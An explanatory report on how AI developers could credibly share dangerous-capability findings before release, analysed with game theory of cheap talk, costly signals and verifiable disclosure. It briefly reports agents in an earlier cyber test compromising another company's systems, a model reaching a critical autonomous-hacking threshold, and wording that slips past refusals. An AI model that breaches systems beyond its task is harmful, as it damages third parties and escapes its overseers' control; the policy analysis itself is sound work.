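# Credible disclosure of dangerous-capability findings between AI developers before release

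## What developers could tell each other before release, and why they might not be believed

AI developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test each new model before offering it to outside customers. Some of these tests check for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping a non-expert build a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or acting outside instructions. A dangerous-capability finding is a result showing that a model has, or may have, such an ability. The developer then knows something its competitors do not, and one of them may be close to building a model with the same ability.

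Credible disclosure between developers means truthfully telling a rival about a dangerous-capability finding before release, in a way that gives the rival good reason to believe it. The developer has to want to tell, the rival has to have some reason to believe what it hears, and somebody has to be able to check the statement against the facts. Meeting one of these requirements can leave the others unmet. A law that obliges developers to report does not make the reports accurate, and even an excellent method of checking is no use if nobody discloses anything.

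### From internal test to release

In the full sequence, a developer tests its model internally, makes a finding, sends a message to rivals, takes part in a joint evaluation (in which another developer tests the model or helps test it), and then releases the model. The message and the joint evaluation are optional.

Testing starts late because developers often discover a model's abilities only once they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. Staff then try to get the model to show everything it can do, which the field calls elicitation. The results depend a good deal on how hard they try. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system centred on the US government, notes that extra software around a model, or further work on it after training, may bring out abilities that were not visible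 before. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

OpenAI went through much of this sequence in public with Astra, which it launched in September 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for dangerous abilities, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On 1 September, OpenAI stated outright in *Path to Astra*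 (2026) that the model met this threshold. Between the two posts, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI addressed the August statement to the public and to the safety and security communities. Rivals could read it too, but it contained no test results. A private message to them could come earlier and contain more information. Some private contact does exist. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with its two main competitors for several weeks.

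Joint evaluation of an unreleased model is harder to arrange. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a binding agreement to stress-test each other's models, but the draft covered only models already on sale, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of an American news report. Developers have given more access to outside assessors, which are independent bodies that can examine a developer's models or records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine some OpenAI models that are not yet available to the public.

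If harm can start inside the company, a warning timed to a model's release may come too late, because developers can use the model internally before then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's own account, that the company's staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of its development. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than anything they sell. OpenAI says that it put Astra and similar models through an alignment test (a check on whether a model acts as its developer intends) that could block internal use. But research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that many times developers had not put internal safeguards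 in place.

### Capabilities, incidents and vulnerabilities

*Path to Astra* contains three kinds of bad news that developers could send each other. The first is a capability finding, which describes what a model could do; in this case, Astra meets the Critical threshold. The second is an incident, something that has already happened, such as when agents in an earlier OpenAI cyber test compromised another company's systems. The third is a vulnerability, a weakness in a particular product that somebody can repair. During one evaluation, Astra discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the software it was attacking, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

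*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to one. AI models have vulnerabilities too, such as wording that gets past their refusals. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, also lists "capabilities of concern" separately from vulnerabilities. It warns against confusing incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, with information sharing, which is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. A capability finding before release will often involve no event, so a rule triggered only by incidents would miss it.

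The distinction also affects how easily a recipient can believe a disclosure. The recipient of a software vulnerability report can usually test the flaw on their own copy of the software. An incident tends to leave traces in somebody else's records. A capability finding rests on a model that only the developer holds and on tests that the developer has reasons to keep private. Even demonstrating a working exploit proves only that the flaw exists, not that a model found it unaided.

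Publishing the tests in full would make findings easier to believe but create other problems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite for attacks on models' safeguards, describes the trade-off. A credible result needs clear methods, evidence, scoring rules and reproducibility, but publishing exact prompts can make misuse easier and makes it harder to show that a model did not train on them. The benchmark's solution is to publish aggregate results and give detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Sharing that evidence with a rival developer is awkward because the rival is both an affected organisation and a competitor.

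### Why a rival would want to know early

Suppose developer A finds that its new model can run cyberattacks unaided, and developer B is a few months behind. If B's next model is likely to develop the same ability, A's finding gives B early warning. B could test for it sooner, isolate its training systems before the ability appears, or hold back a launch.

There is some evidence that abilities arrive in this way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well its models predict text, where lower is better. According to PYMNTS, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged along the way. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that most of a model's intelligence comes from this general process and that developers mostly harness it afterwards.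 If so, rivals who improve the same process should see similar abilities emerge. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adds that better algorithms and cheaper hardware let developers behind the leaders reproduce earlier leading models for much less money.

This is far from a timetable. The figures cover one company's models, so extending them to a rival's is an inference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that differences in data and in how models split up text make scores hard to compare between developers. It also quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which ability would appear at which score. If B cannot infer the danger from its own measurements, however, a truthful disclosure from A is more useful to B.

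Disclosure may also harm A. Pachocki conceded that publishing the measurements "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. The Frontier Model Forum observes that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear competitive disadvantage, regulatory penalties or legal liability. A true statement can also lead a competitor to race. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes a developer that does so after learning that its competitors are putting more computing power into automated AI research. News of a powerful new ability could plausibly prompt the same response.

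### Three ways to mislead

A developer may understate its finding to avoid delay. Reaching a high threshold can interrupt development, as it did with Astra, and a competitor or regulator who hears of a severe result may press for further delay. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* predicts that developers will be reluctant to disclose stress-test results that point to weak safeguards. Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety, though an Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. A developer can also understate a capability without lying, by putting little effort into elicitation and accurately reporting the low score that results.

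A may instead overstate the finding to slow a rival. If B pauses because A's warning sounds grave, A gains time. This motive is hard to detect because an exaggerated warning looks like a cautious one. Both a careful company and a manipulative one would say "we cannot rule out" after a few days of testing. (In Astra's case, OpenAI's later tests pointed the same way as its warning.) Overstatement can also be innocent. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* predicts that vague definitions will lead companies to report too much, for fear of liability if they stay quiet. Once B thinks that A might exaggerate, it will give less weight to A's true warnings too, even if it never catches A exaggerating.

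A can also leave things out. Suppose A tells B that its model failed to break into a hardened system, but does not mention that it succeeded once testers gave it better tools. A's statement is true but misleading, and checking it would not reveal the omission. Companies often have a respectable excuse for omitting information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) anticipates that companies worried about security may give outside evaluators only high-level information about internal tests. Voluntary disclosures in cybersecurity are also often incomplete, according to the research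 that *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* draws on.

### A worked example

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offers a way to work out when to believe a message. Private information is something one party knows and the other does not, in this case A's test result. A message is whatever A chooses to tell B about that result, true or false, and silence can also count as a message. A payoff is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for one party, all things considered. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain because no single driver gains by switching sides. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and the same situation can have several.

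The following example is hypothetical, including its numbers. Developer A has tested a new model, and developer B has a similar model nearly ready. A's finding is severe with probability 0.3 and mild otherwise. Both developers know these odds, but only A knows the actual finding. A sends B a message, and B then either launches its model or waits for joint evaluation.

| A's finding | B waits for joint evaluation | B goes ahead |
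|---|---|---|
| Severe (probability 0.3) | A gets g − 1, B gets 0 | A gets −5, B gets −6 |
| Mild (probability 0.7) | A gets g − 1, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets +4 |

Assuming B's model resembles A's, launching is profitable for B if the ability is mild and disastrous if it is severe. B's payoff from waiting is zero. A loses 1 from joint evaluation, through staff time and exposure of its work to a competitor. The value to A of the lead it gains while B waits is g, which might be close to zero if A has to wait as well, or large if A can keep selling and training. A loses 5 if B launches in the severe case because the harm spills over, for instance through an attack on A's own systems or a public reaction against the whole industry.

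B's choice depends on the probability p it assigns to a severe finding. Going ahead gives B an average payoff of −6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 10p. This is positive only when p is below 0.4, so B waits if p is at least 0.4. (At exactly 0.4 B is indifferent, and the example assumes it waits.) The cut-off depends only on B's payoffs. If B's payoff from a severe outcome were −16 instead of −6, the cut-off would drop to 0.2 and B would wait without hearing anything from A.

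With the original numbers and no news from A, B puts the chance of the severe case at 0.3 and launches, for an expected value of +1. If B could see A's result, it would wait in the severe case and launch in the mild one, for an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Seeing the result is therefore worth 1.8 to B. But B has only A's report of it, which will change B's decision only if it raises B's estimate from 0.3 to at least 0.4.

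## Game theory of statements that cannot be checked

Economists call a message from A to B cheap talk if A loses nothing by sending it, it does not bind A to anything, and B cannot check it. Such a message may still be true, and B may still be right to act on it, depending on whether A would gain by lying.

Suppose B takes A at its word. If the finding is severe, A gets g − 1 by being honest and loses 5 by falsely saying "mild", because B then launches. Honesty is therefore better whenever g is positive. If the finding is mild, A gets 0 by being honest and g − 1 by falsely saying "severe". So A is honest in both cases only if g is at most 1, meaning that the lead it gains while B waits is worth no more than the cost of a joint evaluation.

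Now let g be 3. A gains 2 from a false alarm, so it says "severe" whatever it has found. B can work this out from the payoffs, so it learns nothing from the message, keeps its estimate at 0.3, and launches. Different wording would not help, because A wants B to wait whether or not the finding is severe and would always pick the words most likely to make it wait.

Both developers lose from this. B's expected payoff is 1, when it could have been 2.8. A's is 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5, because B ignores its warning even when the warning is true. If B could trust A, A would get 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. So before A tests its model, it would be better off by 2.1 if it could make itself unable to lie, but once it has a mild result, it would rather lie.

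### When talk is enough

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that free talk can be useful but does not guarantee a good outcome. In their main example, a job applicant, Sally, knows her own ability, and an employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job. Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other if her ability is high, and 0 and 1 respectively if it is low. She will tell the truth, and the employer can believe her, because the wrong job is bad for her too. If she instead gets 2 from the demanding job even when her ability is low, she claims high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing.

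They call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. A's warning is self-signalling when g is below 1, but not when g is 3, because A then wants the warning to be believed even if it is false, like the Sally who wants the demanding job regardless.

Even when A has no motive to lie, there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which B ignores everything A says. If B isn't listening, A may as well speak at random, and if A speaks at random, B is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin consider this equilibrium absurd between people who share a language, since listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. AI developers share English, but they do not fully share a vocabulary for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's "Critical", for example, is a level in its own rulebook,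 and a rival that draws the line elsewhere could misread an honest warning.

### Why warnings become vague

Real findings come in degrees, and two developers may agree about most things without agreeing about everything. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this intermediate case. A sender observes a number and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible numbers into bands and in effect reports only which band the number falls in. Under further assumptions, communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself stands.)

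Suppose, for example, that severity runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. B wants its level of caution to match the true severity, while A wants B's caution to be higher than that by a small amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between B's caution and the level that side prefers. If b is 0.05, A can credibly report at most three bands of severity: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. B then sets its caution at the midpoint of the reported band, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

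Suppose the true severity is 0.45 and A wants B to act as if it were 0.50. B would act as if severity were 0.73 if A reported the top band, which is 0.23 too high for A, and 0.30 if A reported honestly, which is 0.20 too low. The only lie available would leave B further from 0.50 than the truth does, so A reports honestly. If B believed exact numbers, A would report 0.50, and B would soon learn to discount A's reports.

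As b grows, there are fewer bands. A can use seven if b is 0.01 but only two if b is 0.1, and once b reaches 0.25 its messages carry no information. The bands also get wider towards the top, because A is tempted to exaggerate. With b at 0.05, the gravest warning covers more than half the scale. B should therefore expect a rival's most alarming messages to be the least precise, even when the rival is truthful.

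A short scale with a few named levels may therefore be the most detail a competitor could believe, and need not be a sign of evasion. But the model assumes both sides know b. In practice, B has to guess how much A would gain from B's delay, and will misread the bands if it guesses wrong.

### Facts and promises

A developer may say, "Our model can run cyberattacks unaided, and we will hold it back until others have tested it." The first claim concerns a fact, and is already true or false when the developer speaks, while the second concerns an intention, which the developer can still change. Crawford and Sobel's model and the worked example cover facts, while Farrell and Rabin cover both facts and intentions.

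Another test for statements of intention is whether they are self-committing, meaning that the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to do what they said. If two friends want to eat together and one tells the other which restaurant she is going to, her message is both self-committing and self-signalling. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither, because each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If launching early is always the better choice for each developer, promises to hold back will fail in the same way, even when the other side believes them.

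The case is harder when both sides would keep the agreement if they trusted each other. Robert Aumann analyzed this case in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). As Farrell and Rabin present his argument, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, must each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits, they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Artemis promises to hunt stag. If Calliope believes her, Artemis does best by keeping the promise, since 9 beats 8. But even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise in either case, so Calliope can't learn from it which one Artemis will hunt.

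Holding back a model can have the same structure. Both developers might be safest if both wait, but A also gains if B waits while A launches. So A would say "we will hold back" whether or not it intended to.

Farrell and Rabin accepted that this argument had force but suspected that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. They also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. Experiments give each side some support. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found that players coordinated well when the sender chose a message before choosing an action. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* also reports that communication moved players towards the better outcome, but agreements were fragile when the payoffs made players strictly prefer one particular choice by the other side, as Aumann had argued. Agreements with a developer that gains whenever its rival waits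 would be fragile for the same reason.

If B can see that A is keeping its promise to wait, A's warning becomes easier to believe. Waiting shrinks A's lead g towards zero, and once g is below 1, A has no reason to exaggerate. A promise that B cannot check does not have this effect, because B then has two claims to doubt instead of one.

### Warnings that cost something

People often make a claim believable by doing something that would be harder to do if the claim were false. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys the theory, which began with Michael Spence's model of education. In that model, an employer cannot see a worker's ability, but able workers find education easier, so they can distinguish themselves by getting more of it. This works even if education makes no one more productive, as long as less able workers find that much education too hard to be worth getting.

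In the worked example, suppose that using the word "severe" lowers A's payoff by k, perhaps because regulators start to look into its work or because the warning leaks and alarms customers. A loses k whether the warning is true or false. If B believes the warning, A's payoff from giving it is g − 1 − k in both cases.

The table gives A's payoffs, assuming B believes whatever it hears. A developer with a severe finding will warn if g − 1 − k is at least −5, so k can be at most g + 4. A developer with a mild finding will not warn if g − 1 − k is at most 0, so k must be at least g − 1. Full honesty therefore requires g − 1 ≤ k ≤ g + 4. If g is 3, the cost k must be between 2 and 7.

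| Cost of saying "severe" | Severe finding: A warns / says "mild" | Mild finding: A warns / says "mild" | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 / −5 | 1 / 0 | Warns in both cases |
| k = 4 | −2 / −5 | −2 / 0 | Warns only if the finding is severe |
| k = 8 | −6 / −5 | −6 / 0 | Never warns |

If sending a warning lowers A's payoff by 1, A still gains from false alarms, so B cannot trust a warning. At 4, A warns only if its finding is severe, so B can safely wait when warned. At 8, A would rather accept the consequences of B's launch than send a warning, so it reports a severe finding as "mild".

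A gains g + 4 from being believed when the finding is severe, but only g − 1 when it is mild. If warning B requires A to give up an amount between those two, A will warn only when the finding is severe. This range is always 5 wide because A loses 5 if B launches in the severe case. If the damage did not spill over to A, both gains would be g − 1, and the range would shrink to a single point. Warnings that require a sacrifice are thus most useful for dangers that A shares.

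B could still refuse to believe a warning within this range. Under the intuitive criterion, a rule for such cases in Sobel's survey, a listener should give no weight to the possibility that a message came from someone who could never have gained by sending it. At a cost of 4, an A with a mild finding would lose 2 by warning even if B believed the warning, so B should conclude that the finding is severe.

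Making a statement credible this way lowers an honest developer's payoff. When k is 4, A's expected payoff is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. That is better than the −1.5 it gets when B ignores it, but worse than the 0.6 it would get if B could see the result without A having to signal. The smallest k that keeps A honest is 2, which gives A an expected payoff of 0. Sobel notes that the sender never does better by signalling in this way than if the receiver had known the truth from the start.

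Costs below the range can make warnings partly credible if B can choose at random when it is indifferent. With k at 1, A can warn after every severe finding and about 64% of mild ones. A then warns three-quarters of the time, and 40% of its warnings are true, which is exactly B's cut-off, so B is indifferent. If B waits after half of these warnings, neither developer can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A gains, but B's expected payoff is still 1, the same as with no message.

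A regulator that penalizes or investigates every severe report raises k. Raising k from 1 to 4 would make warnings believable, but raising it to 8 would stop them altogether. No single value of k would suit every developer. Setting k at 4 keeps A honest if its lead is worth anything from 0 to 5, but if the lead is worth 8, A will raise a false alarm anyway.

### Competitors who share private data

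Economists have studied when rival firms would share what they know about their market or their own costs. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, modeled firms that each have private information about demand and then choose how much to produce. In the only equilibrium she found, they share nothing. In *Information Transmission* (Gal-Or, 1986), she showed that the incentives reverse when the private information is about each firm's own costs, and that they depend on whether firms compete through quantities or prices. *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1993) argues that a few simple principles explain most of these apparently conflicting results. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, found that quid pro quo sharing can be an equilibrium, and leave the firms better off, if their costs rise steeply enough with output.

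These papers mainly concern whether a firm wants to share information. The usual assumption in this literature is that firms can hide information but cannot lie about it, as Goltsman and Pavlov (2014) point out in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*. Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, dropped that assumption and found that firms able to mislead their competitors always do.

If rivals believed each other's announcements, every firm would claim to have the lowest possible costs so that competitors would expect it to produce a lot and cut back their own output. Ziv adds that nobody would catch the lie, because a firm's cost data sit in internal accounts that no outside auditor examines. A developer's test results similarly sit in its own records.

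Goltsman and Pavlov give an example in which two firms have unit costs of either 0 or 2, and the market price is 3 minus their total output. Low-cost firms produce as much as their capacity allows, taken here to be 0.8. If both firms have high costs and admit it, each produces one-third of a unit and earns about 0.11. If one claims low costs, the other cuts its output to 0.1, and the liar earns about 0.20. Before learning their own costs, both firms would prefer an honest exchange, but a firm that turns out to have high costs is better off lying. A is in the same position in the worked example.

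Ziv proposes making announcements costly. Firms can burn money or, less wastefully, pay each other, although the cost sometimes exceeds the benefit of sharing. Goltsman and Pavlov propose a neutral mediator. Each firm reports its costs privately, and the mediator makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies can still lead its rival to produce less, but it must now choose its own output without knowing what the rival will do. If 80% of firms have low costs, a high-cost firm expects to earn 0.0302 by telling the truth and 0.0289 by lying to the mediator. If the firms spoke directly, lying would earn it 0.0485.

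The mediator has leverage because each firm wants to learn something from the other. In the worked example, A has nothing to learn from B, so a mediator could not keep A honest by withholding information. The method looks more promising when both developers have new findings and each one's plans depend on what the other has found.

Ziv's result also has limits. Goltsman and Pavlov prove that cheap talk fails under a broader set of conditions than his, but they give examples where it works when those conditions do not hold. In these models, a strong competitor also makes its rivals retreat. If news of a powerful AI model makes them race instead, A would want to look weak. B would then have to worry about understatement, and if B did not know which reaction A expected, it would not know whether to adjust A's claims up or down.

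### Whether reputation keeps developers honest

A penalty that fell only on false warnings would work better than the cost k. Any penalty of at least g − 1, however large, would keep A honest, and a truthful A would never incur it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most earlier theory into models where speakers can withhold information but not lie, and models of cheap talk. Models with a penalty for lying fall between the two. Reputation is the obvious source of such a penalty, since the same few developers will deal with each other many times.

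Suppose B believes A's warnings until it catches a false one, and then ignores A for good. When g is 3, A gains 2 today from a false alarm. Being believed is worth 2.1 to A at each later release, as calculated above. Let d be the chance that B discovers the lie before the next release, and let N be the number of later releases A expects, with distant ones counting for less if A is impatient. A does at least as well by being honest if 2.1 × d × N is at least 2.

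If B always discovers a lie, one later release is enough to keep A honest. A needs to expect about two later releases if B discovers half of its lies, and nearly five if B discovers only one in five. Reputation can therefore keep A honest, but only if B can detect lies later, A has some patience, and A will still need B's trust in the future.

Detection is probably the weakest of these for dangerous-capability findings. A joint evaluation might show that A's model is less dangerous than A said, but A could answer that its early tests looked worse. Understatement through weak elicitation is no easier to catch, because the model really did get the low score. If B punishes every warning that turns out to be wrong, it will also punish developers that warn early in good faith, and they will learn to wait until they are certain.

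Punishing A also hurts B, which loses 1.8 per release when it stops listening to a source that would otherwise be honest. A may therefore expect B to forgive it eventually, which weakens the threat.

Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar problem, in which one of two competing producers proposes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both plan to retaliate against cheating and neither is too impatient, the agreement can sustain itself. But the proposer would like its rival to cut output even if it intends to cheat, so the proposal does not prove good faith. They add that it could if a producer caught cheating ended up much worse off than if nobody had tried to cooperate. Rivals have the same reason to doubt a developer that proposes a mutual pause.

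A race to release makes honesty harder to sustain. Suppose the current model offers A an unusually valuable lead, so that g is 10 for this release and 3 for later ones. A false alarm now gains A 9. If B would discover it one time in five, A must expect more than 21 later releases for honesty to be the better choice, compared with five before. And if A thinks this lead would last, it may not expect to need B's trust again. Reputation may be enough for routine warnings between companies that expect to compete for years, but it gives B much less reason to believe a warning about a model that could decide the race.

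## Game theory of findings that can be proved, and of silence

Reputation keeps A honest only if B can catch its lies afterwards. But A has no use for lies if B believes only verifiable disclosures, which are statements backed by evidence that could not exist if the statements were false. A can still stay silent or be vague.

In the worked example with g at 3, an A with a mild finding wanted to claim a severe one, but it can't if it has to prove the claim. As long as A always tests its model, B can wait when it sees proof of a severe ability and launch when it doesn't. A's expected payoff is then 0.6 and B's is 2.8, the same as if B could see the result itself.

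This works because B knows that A has tested and that A would want to prove a severe finding. Without that knowledge, B has to work out what A's silence means.

### Why silence gives the speaker away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a box of apples. Customers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may label the box or leave it blank, but any label must be true. A customer who sees a blank box should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, a customer should read "at least six" as exactly six.

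Economists call this process unraveling. Suppose a shared test grades a model's hacking ability from 1 to 4, with each grade equally likely. Developer A wants developer B to be as cautious as possible, and B sets its caution equal to the grade it expects.

If B learned nothing from silence, it would expect a grade of 2.5, so an A with a 3 or a 4 would do better by showing its result. Once B realises this, it takes silence to mean a 1 or a 2 and expects 1.5. Then an A with a 2 also does better by showing its result. Only an A with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing its result, so B takes silence to mean a 1.

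In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved the result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always show everything, so in equilibrium the buyer never thinks worse of the product than the full facts justify. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if some were too high, others would have to be too low. Since none are too low, every estimate must match what the salesman knows.

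Neither argument relies on reputation. Grossman's seller has no competitors and deals with each customer only once. If unraveling worked between AI developers, B could trust A's disclosures even in the last round of a race.

### What the argument assumes

Unraveling depends on several assumptions:

- A cannot make a false statement, and B can check a true one at no cost.
- Disclosure costs A nothing.
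- B knows that A has the information. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- A always wants to push B's belief in the same direction, and B knows which direction that is.
- B can adjust its behaviour to small differences in what it believes.
- B works out what silence implies. Whether people actually do so is a matter for experiments.

The statement also has to be specific enough to check. Grossman's example of a statement too vague to check is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model poses no serious cyber risk" is also too vague, but "The model broke into 14 of these 20 systems using these tools" can be checked, at least in principle.

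The assumption about direction fails when the listener can use proof against the speaker. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) give the example of a buyer who gains nothing from proving exactly how much she values a product, because the monopolist then charges her that amount. They show that such settings can have equilibria with full, partial or no disclosure. A developer that proves exactly how its model gained a new ability could be in the buyer's position if its rival can use the proof to catch up.

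### When B can only wait or launch

B has only two choices in the worked example, too few to guarantee unraveling. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, explain that the seller of a very good product may not mind if customers confuse it with a worse one, as long as they still buy it. The seller then has no reason to prove the difference.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a seller profits only from a premium package. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a customer buys the package only if she expects quality of at least 0.75. The seller proves that quality is at least 0.5 whenever that is true. The customer's estimate is then exactly 0.75, so she buys the package half the time. If he always revealed the exact quality, she would buy it a quarter of the time.

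A developer that wanted its rival to launch could withhold the exact severity figure and prove only that it was below some high limit. The rival would then launch in some cases where the exact figure would have made it wait.

With three options, the groupings can be less obvious. When the seller also earns something from the basic product, his best equilibrium can put qualities between 0.25 and about 0.31 in the same group as those above about 0.69. A rival choosing between no release, a limited release and a full release could likewise receive a single message that covers two separate ranges of findings.

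These games also have an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything, and Shishkin and colleagues show that it is the best one for the listener. The worked example has both kinds of equilibrium if A always tests, can prove a mild finding, and wants B to launch whatever the truth is. (A might want this if a pause by B would lead regulators to demand that A pause too.) In one, A never shows anything and B launches because B's estimate stays at 0.3. If A has a mild finding, it has no reason to prove it, because B launches anyway.

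In another equilibrium, A proves every mild finding, and B waits if it sees no proof. B's expected payoff is then 2.8, compared with 1 if A never shows anything. Because the outcome depends on what each side expects, B has good reason to announce in advance that it will treat silence as bad news.

### When A may not have run the test

B may not know whether A has anything to show, and this can prevent unraveling. Ali and colleagues trace this obstacle to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Dye asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings.

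Suppose again that A wants B to launch regardless of the truth, and that A shows every mild result it has. A has run the test with probability e, which does not depend on how dangerous the model is. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are mild and 300 are severe. If e is 0.9, A shows proof for 630 of the mild models and is silent about the other 70 and all 300 severe ones. After silence, B should therefore put the chance of a severe ability at 300/370, or 0.81.

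If e is 0.3, A shows proof for only 210 models and is silent about the other 790. The 300 severe cases make up 38% of those 790. In general, B's estimate after silence is 0.3/(1 − 0.7e). This reaches B's cut-off of 0.4 when e is about 0.36, so B waits only if it thinks A is at least that likely to have run the test.

If A instead wants B to wait, it shows severe results and withholds mild ones. B's estimate after silence is then 0.3(1 − e)/(1 − 0.3e), which falls as testing becomes more likely.

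| Chance that A ran the test | B's estimate of "severe" after silence, if A wants B to launch | B's estimate of "severe" after silence, if A wants B to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When developer A has almost certainly run the test, its silence is either very alarming or very reassuring to developer B, depending on what A wants B to do. If B cannot tell what A wants, it may learn almost nothing from the silence.

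B would benefit from knowing which tests A has run, even without seeing the results. When A wants B to launch and e is 0.3, B launches after silence and gets an expected payoff of 1. If B could see whether A had run the test, it would wait when A had tested but shown nothing, and launch when A had not tested. Its expected payoff would rise to 1.54.

When e is 0.9, the same information raises B's payoff only from 2.52 to 2.62, because B already assumes A has tested. The gain is largest, at about 0.64, when e is near 0.36 and B is least sure how to respond to silence. A list of completed tests is therefore most useful when testing is patchy. The list also reveals less about A's model than the results would, so A may be more willing to share it.

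Both developers also need to agree on what A could have disclosed. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a signal's content depends as much on the messages the sender did not send as on the one it did. If A has never heard of a test that B considers routine, B will read too much into A's silence about it.

Even if A tests frequently, it can still hide some low results. Suppose results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, A wants B to think its result is high, and B can respond to small differences. If there is a 0.9 probability that A has tested, A will show results above 0.24 and hide the rest, because B's average estimate after silence is also 0.24. If the probability is 0.5, A will hide results below 0.41.

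A may also have run the test and learned nothing from it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test usually reveals a product's true quality but is occasionally inconclusive. B would then need to know both whether A had run the test and whether it had worked.

### When proof is costly

According to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia (1983) showed that when disclosure has a fixed cost, speakers disclose only results above a threshold, and that this threshold rises with the cost.

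On the same scale from 0 to 1, suppose that B knows A has tested and that proving a result lowers A's payoff by c. If A hides every result below a threshold t, B's estimate after silence is t/2. If A's result is exactly t, A is indifferent between proving it and staying silent when t − c = t/2, so the threshold is 2c. A hides results below 0.2 when c is 0.1, and below 0.6 when c is 0.3. When c is 0.5 or more, A never discloses.

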